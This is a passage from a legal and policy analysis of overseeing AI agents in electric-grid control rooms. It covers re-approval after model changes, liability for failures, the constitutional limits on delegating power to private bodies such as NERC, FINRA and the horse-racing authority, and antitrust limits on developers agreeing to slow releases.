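An agent should need fresh approval after any change that could alter what it does or how much damage it could cause. Such changes include a new version of the model, new instructions, tools or data sources, a connection to more equipment, and a higher cap. A lower cap or an identical replacement part should not need approval. Feng and colleagues would also require an agent's certificate to be renewed when its tools or environment change, with a quicker procedure for minor updates. The EU's AI Act requires a new assessment after a substantial modification, except for changes that the provider planned and assessed at the start. A new version of the model should never count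 as minor without tests, because it can be less reliable than its predecessor, as OpenAI found with GPT-6.1 Astra. The utility would need a contract that keeps the approved version running until the review of the next one is complete. The review could take months. A Reliability Coordinator has four months to review a remedial action scheme, while OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra seven weeks after shelving GPT-6.1.

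### Who answers for a failure

Whoever controlled the cause of a failure should normally answer for it. But under a standard like the invented one, the utility would answer for nearly everything, because NERC could not fine the developer.

| Cause of a harmful power cut | Who controlled it | Who would answer to NERC | Who should answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The utility set the barrier at 300 MW instead of 100 | Utility | Utility | Utility |
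| The utility gave the Reliability Coordinator wrong line ratings | Utility | Utility | Utility |
| The developer changed the model without notice | Developer | Utility | Developer, and the utility if it did not check the version |
| The developer concealed poor test results | Developer | Utility | Developer |
| The Reliability Coordinator approved the agent without reviewing the studies | Reliability Coordinator | Reliability Coordinator, and perhaps the utility | Reliability Coordinator |
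| The agent misjudged an emergency within its approved limits | No one fully | Perhaps no one, if the utility met every requirement | Utility, for correcting the problem |

Congress would have to give a regulator authority over developers to make them answer directly, as Covino and Thomas propose. Until then, a utility can only seek protection in its contract. CISA and its partners advise operators to have suppliers disclose any sign that their AI can give improper advice or take inappropriate action, and to agree with suppliers on who is responsible for what.

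European law could place more of the burden on the utility. A utility that used a general-purpose AI system that was not high-risk to control load shedding could become its provider and take on the provider's duties. This discourages companies from improvising with general-purpose products, but it also requires a utility to document a model it did not build.

The approver should be accountable for the quality of its review, including whether its engineers were competent, examined the evidence and gave written reasons. If it had to pay for every accident, it would have good reason to refuse every application, since it gains nothing when an agent works well. Without any accountability, it might approve an agent without reading the studies.

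Approval should not protect a utility that withheld information or exceeded the approved limits. If an agent fails within those limits and the utility has met its duties, a fine would punish the utility for a risk the approver accepted. The utility should still have to report the failure and suspend the agent until the Reliability Coordinator has reconsidered the cap. Customers who lost power might want compensation, which a reliability standard does not provide.

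## Can Congress lawfully give a private body this power?

Under the private nondelegation doctrine, Congress may let a private body help write and enforce federal rules only if a government agency stays in control. NERC's role in writing standards probably satisfies this doctrine, because no standard binds anyone until FERC approves it. But FERC cannot rewrite a standard, and appeals courts disagree about how closely an agency must supervise private enforcement. An exact copy of NERC for AI would have both problems.

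### From coal prices to telephone subsidies

Two Supreme Court cases about coal show what power Congress can and cannot give a private body. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Court struck down a law that let most of the industry set wages and hours for the rest. In *Sunshine Anthracite Coal v. Adkins* (1940), it upheld a law under which boards of coal producers proposed minimum prices and a federal commission could approve, reject or change them.

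The Court returned to the question in June 2025, in *FCC v. Consumers' Research*. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) uses a private company to help run a fund that subsidises telephone and internet service, and the company's forecasts determine how much telecom carriers must pay in. According to the Fifth Circuit's opinion in *National Horsemen's Benevolent and Protective Association v. Black* (2026), the Court upheld this arrangement because the FCC appoints the company's board, approves its budget and can revise its figures before they take effect. The company also makes no policy and was "just doing arithmetic". NERC makes policy, and FERC does not appoint its trustees, so the 2025 ruling only partly helps NERC.

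### Three appeals courts and a horse-racing law

In 2020 Congress gave a private non-profit, the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority, the job of writing and enforcing national rules on doping and racetrack safety, under the supervision of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). At first the FTC had to approve any rule that was consistent with the law, even if it disagreed with the policy. When the authority restricted certain horseshoes, the FTC told objectors that it had no power to question the choice.

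In November 2022 the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, struck the law down for this reason. Congress responded within weeks by letting the FTC "abrogate, add to, and modify" the authority's rules, wording it borrowed from the law that governs FINRA. Three appeals courts have since accepted the authority's power to write rules but split over its power to enforce them. On 30 June 2025 the Supreme Court set aside all three rulings and told the courts to reconsider the cases in light of *Consumers' Research*.

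| Appeals court | Latest ruling | Writing rules | Enforcing rules | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fifth Circuit | 11 June 2026 | Lawful | Unlawful | The court has put its ruling on hold |
| Sixth Circuit | 17 December 2025 | Lawful | Lawful | Oklahoma and others have asked the Supreme Court to review it |
| Eighth Circuit | 20 September 2024 | Lawful | Lawful | Set aside in 2025, with no new ruling by July 2026 |

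The authority and its contractor can open an investigation, demand records, search a stable and impose a fine before the FTC becomes involved. In one case, investigators found two buckets of a newly banned substance in a vet's trailer. He had bought it long before the ban and forgotten about it, but the authority fined him $5,000 and barred him from practice for 14 months. The FTC declined to review the case.

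The Fifth Circuit held that review after the penalty comes too late. It compared the arrangement to a city that lets car enthusiasts stop and ticket speeding drivers, with the police reviewing the fines afterwards. Even with that review, the enthusiasts would still be enforcing the law. The court also objected that the authority can sue for an injunction without asking the FTC.

The Sixth Circuit's *State of Oklahoma v. United States* (2025) reached the opposite conclusion. The authority "yields to FTC supervision", the court's chief judge wrote, as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Sixth Circuit Again Finds Horseracing Safety Law Constitutional* (2025). The FTC can review any sanction afresh, and the court noted that the authority had never used its power to sue. The FTC could also issue rules to restrain the authority's searches and demands for records. The Fifth Circuit answered that an agency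 cannot use its own rules to rearrange powers Congress assigned by statute.

Both courts considered whether the law is invalid in every application, the hardest kind of challenge to win. Individual trainers and vets can still contest a particular search or fine, and courts have let several such cases proceed, according to FBT Gibbons' *Off to the Races* (2026).

The Supreme Court may settle the disagreement. The docket for *Oklahoma v. United States* (2026) shows that the states filed their petition in May 2026. The Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority completed its response on 28 August, according to its *Certificate of Compliance* (2026).

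### How secure is NERC's power to write standards?

The Fifth Circuit did not mention NERC in its opinion, so the consequences for the grid can only be inferred. FERC has more control than the FTC had in 2022, because it can reject a standard on policy grounds. But it has less than the SEC, which can change FINRA's rules itself.

In 2022 the Fifth Circuit called the SEC's general power to make rules the "key distinction" between FINRA and the horse-racing authority. That court and the Sixth Circuit accepted the authority's rules only after the FTC had gained the same power. Neither court had to decide whether a veto on policy grounds, which FERC has, would have been enough.

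The argument for requiring more than a veto is that an agency that cannot rewrite a standard must either accept the private body's text or go without a new one. If FERC rejects a weak revision, utilities keep following the old standard, even if FERC no longer considers it adequate. This concern is greater because FERC must give "due weight" to NERC's expertise.

NERC's defenders can reply that the doctrine exists to stop private parties from binding others, and NERC cannot bind anyone without FERC. When NERC fails to propose a stricter rule, utilities have more freedom. FERC can also order a standard on a specific matter, and the more detail FERC may prescribe, the more clearly NERC is subordinate to it. This reply seems the stronger of the two arguments, and it fits the Supreme Court's 2025 statement that an agency may take private recommendations as long as it "retains decision-making power".

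If a court disagreed, Congress could fix section 215 the way it fixed the horse-racing law, by letting FERC modify standards. Utilities would then lose the protection against federally written standards that they had sought since the 1960s.

### How secure is its enforcement?

The Fifth Circuit listed several powers that the SEC has over FINRA but the FTC lacks over the horse-racing authority. FERC has some of these powers over NERC.

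| Supervisor and private body | Can rewrite the rules | Can enforce the rules itself | Can act against the private body |
|---|---|---|---|
| FTC and the horse-racing authority | Yes, since 2022 | No, apart from a rule on deceptive horse sales | Cannot replace it or remove its directors |
| SEC and FINRA | Yes | Yes | Can end its role or remove directors for cause |
| FERC and NERC | No | Yes | Can act against NERC to secure compliance |

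FERC has used its own enforcement power, for example after the Florida blackout of 2008. NERC's penalties cannot take effect until the 31st day after filing, whereas the horse-racing authority's apply immediately unless suspended. Section 215 also does not let NERC sue for an injunction. FERC therefore helps keep the arrangement lawful by insisting on seeing even minor cases, a requirement NERC has tried to relax.

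NERC is more open to legal challenge over the steps it takes before filing a penalty. Regional Entities don't need FERC's approval to decide whom to investigate, ask for records or negotiate settlements. The Fifth Circuit thought settlements "underscored" the private body's role as the real enforcer, and nearly all of NERC's penalty cases end in settlement. A Texas utility could raise this argument in that court, because federal law lets companies challenge FERC's orders in the appeals court for their home region. The federal power agency that defeated a NERC fine in 2014 won because the government is immune from penalties, so its case did not settle whether Congress could give NERC its role.

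*Alpine Securities v. FINRA* (2024) concerned a harsher sanction, FINRA's attempt to expel a brokerage firm through a fast-track procedure. In a preliminary ruling described by the Cato Institute, the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., concluded that FINRA probably could not expel the firm before the SEC had reviewed the merits, because a later review might come too late to save the firm.

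NERC cannot expel a utility from the grid, and FERC can cancel a fine. But section 215 allows limits on a company's activities, and a request for review does not automatically suspend a penalty. If NERC ordered a utility to switch off an AI system it depended on, and the order took effect before FERC ruled, the utility could cite *Alpine*.

A Reliability Coordinator's refusal to approve an AI agent could face a similar objection. FERC would have approved the standard that required the review, but not the refusal itself. Allowing a quick appeal to FERC would address much of the problem, but FERC would then have to decide technical disputes.

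### Supervisors whom the president can dismiss

For decades Congress could protect the leaders of many agencies from dismissal without good cause. On 29 June 2026, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that this protection was unconstitutional for FTC commissioners. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) notes that the Court explicitly overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 precedent for such protections.

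The ruling covers the heads of agencies that exercise executive power, according to Sidley's *The End of the Independent Agency*. Chief Justice Roberts said that some offices, such as the Federal Reserve and the regular federal courts, do not necessarily have such power, according to Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026). FERC's commissioners issue orders and fines, so the ruling almost certainly applies to them.

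A private regulator must therefore answer to an agency whose leaders the president can dismiss. A president who disliked a rule on testing AI models could replace the officials who approved it. Thomas concludes that an agency's formal independence is no longer a reason to choose it as the supervisor, and relies instead on the independence of the private board, whose members only the board itself could remove.

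That safeguard does the most to protect Thomas's board from the president, but a court could hold it against the board. The Fifth Circuit counted the SEC's power to remove FINRA's directors among the tools that keep FINRA subordinate, and contrasted it with the horse-racing law, under which only the authority's own board can remove directors. The supervisor in Thomas's plan would have other strong powers, including approval of the budget, and those may well be enough to keep the board subordinate.

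Letting the government choose the directors could make the body part of the government. Under a test from a 1995 Supreme Court case about the passenger railway Amtrak, a corporation counts as part of the government if a special law created it, it serves government aims, and the government keeps permanent power to appoint most of its directors. The Fifth Circuit found that the horse-racing authority was private because its founders had incorporated it before Congress acted and it selects its own board. If Congress created an AI body and let the supervisor appoint most of its directors, they would probably count as government officials, and the president might then claim the power to dismiss them too. Thomas suggests that Congress might name only the first independent directors. This probably would not make the body part of the government, because later boards would choose their successors.

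Giving the industry seats on the board may also violate due process, because companies would help regulate their competitors. The horse owners lost on this point, partly because the law bars people with a financial interest in the horses from the authority's board. A board with governors from rival AI developers could not use that defence and would have to rely on its independent majority and the supervisor's review. NERC depends on similar safeguards, since utilities vote on standards that bind their rivals.

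### Frazier's warning about a FINRA for AI

Kevin Frazier, of the University of Texas School of Law, examines these problems in *Move Fast and Delegate Things* (2026). The abstract, reproduced in Legal Theory Blog's *Frazier on Whether a FINRA for AI Survives Constitutional Scrutiny* (2026), begins with the reasons for giving private experts substantial power. Frazier points out that the government lacks expertise and speed, and that its existing institutions are poorly suited to make the investments that research into safety testing needs. Other countries may also be more willing to accept evaluations from an independent system than from one the US government runs alone.

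Frazier calls this argument serious but incomplete. He says that self-regulation under government audit has failed in recurring ways, and that its supporters may not fully acknowledge the constitutional barriers. The horse-racing cases support his second point. Congress modelled the horse-racing law on FINRA's but left out an equivalent of the SEC's power to change FINRA's rules, and a court struck the law down within about two years.

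The Cato Institute's plan for several specialised bodies would leave fewer decisions open to challenge, because the more a decision could compel or exclude a company, the more control the government would have over it. The private bodies could publish test methods, carry out routine audits and issue provisional certificates, but an agency would have to make or review decisions that are more coercive. Congress could set deadlines for these reviews and decide in advance whether a developer may release a model with temporary safeguards while it appeals.

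Such a review can be routine. On the grid, FERC usually lets NERC's penalties take effect without looking further. But a 31-day wait would be far too long if a model were already causing harm, so the agency would need its own power to issue an emergency order.

### When rival developers agree to slow down

Antitrust law limits what developers can agree among themselves. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts usually weigh the benefits of a shared technical standard against its effect on competition, but they need no detailed inquiry to condemn most agreements between rivals to fix prices or limit output.

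A safety motive does not by itself make a private limit on competition lawful. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), a professional society defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court rejected the argument because antitrust law does not let an industry decide for itself that competition is harmful.

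If developers agree only to use the same test for hacking skills, and each decides what to do about its own result, that is close to ordinary standard-setting. But a joint pause in releases could count as a limit on output. An agreement to withhold any model that fails the shared test is harder to classify. Its defenders would have to show that the test measures a real danger and that the developers did not choose the pass mark to keep out a newcomer. That would be harder to prove because current tests are weak.

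A developer that slows down alone has made no agreement, so OpenAI could shelve GPT-6.1 Astra without this antitrust risk. Developers could face it if they answered Amodei's call to slow down by agreeing on a common timetable. The companies' planned Standards Authority would have no government supervisor, so its members would be safest if it published tests and let each member choose its own release dates.

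Government involvement reduces the antitrust risk, because developers that delay a release to comply with a binding federal rule are obeying the law rather than a private agreement. Thomas proposes two remedies that would go further. Congress could create an antitrust exception, and until it does, developers could use a voluntary agreement under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law on industrial mobilisation.

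### What needs a new law

| Step | Possible without a new law? | Who would act |
|---|---|---|
| Publish common tests and admit outside evaluators | Yes, within antitrust limits | Developers |
| Delay a model | Yes | Each developer alone |
| Coordinate safety work with antitrust protection | Yes, for a voluntary agreement under the Defense Production Act | President and developers |
| Buy AI only from companies that meet approved standards | Yes | President |
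| Require every frontier developer to join a body and obey its rules | No | Congress |
| Let that body fine developers or suspend their models | No | Congress |
| Write a binding standard on utilities' use of AI in control rooms | Probably | NERC and FERC |
| Put suppliers of AI models under NERC | No | Congress |

Government purchasing is the strongest tool in the table that needs no new law, and *Governing AI Without Agencies* also recommends tying it to benchmarks. But it works only on companies that want federal contracts, and a later president could drop the condition. Developers can likewise decline to join a voluntary agreement.

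Much of the legal authority already exists for the grid. Section 215 covers the utilities that would use AI to operate the bulk power system, and it allows standards on how they run existing equipment. FERC could therefore order NERC to write a standard on AI in control rooms, much as it ordered the standards for data centres. That standard would raise the same questions about NERC's role as any other, but Congress would not have to create a new body first.
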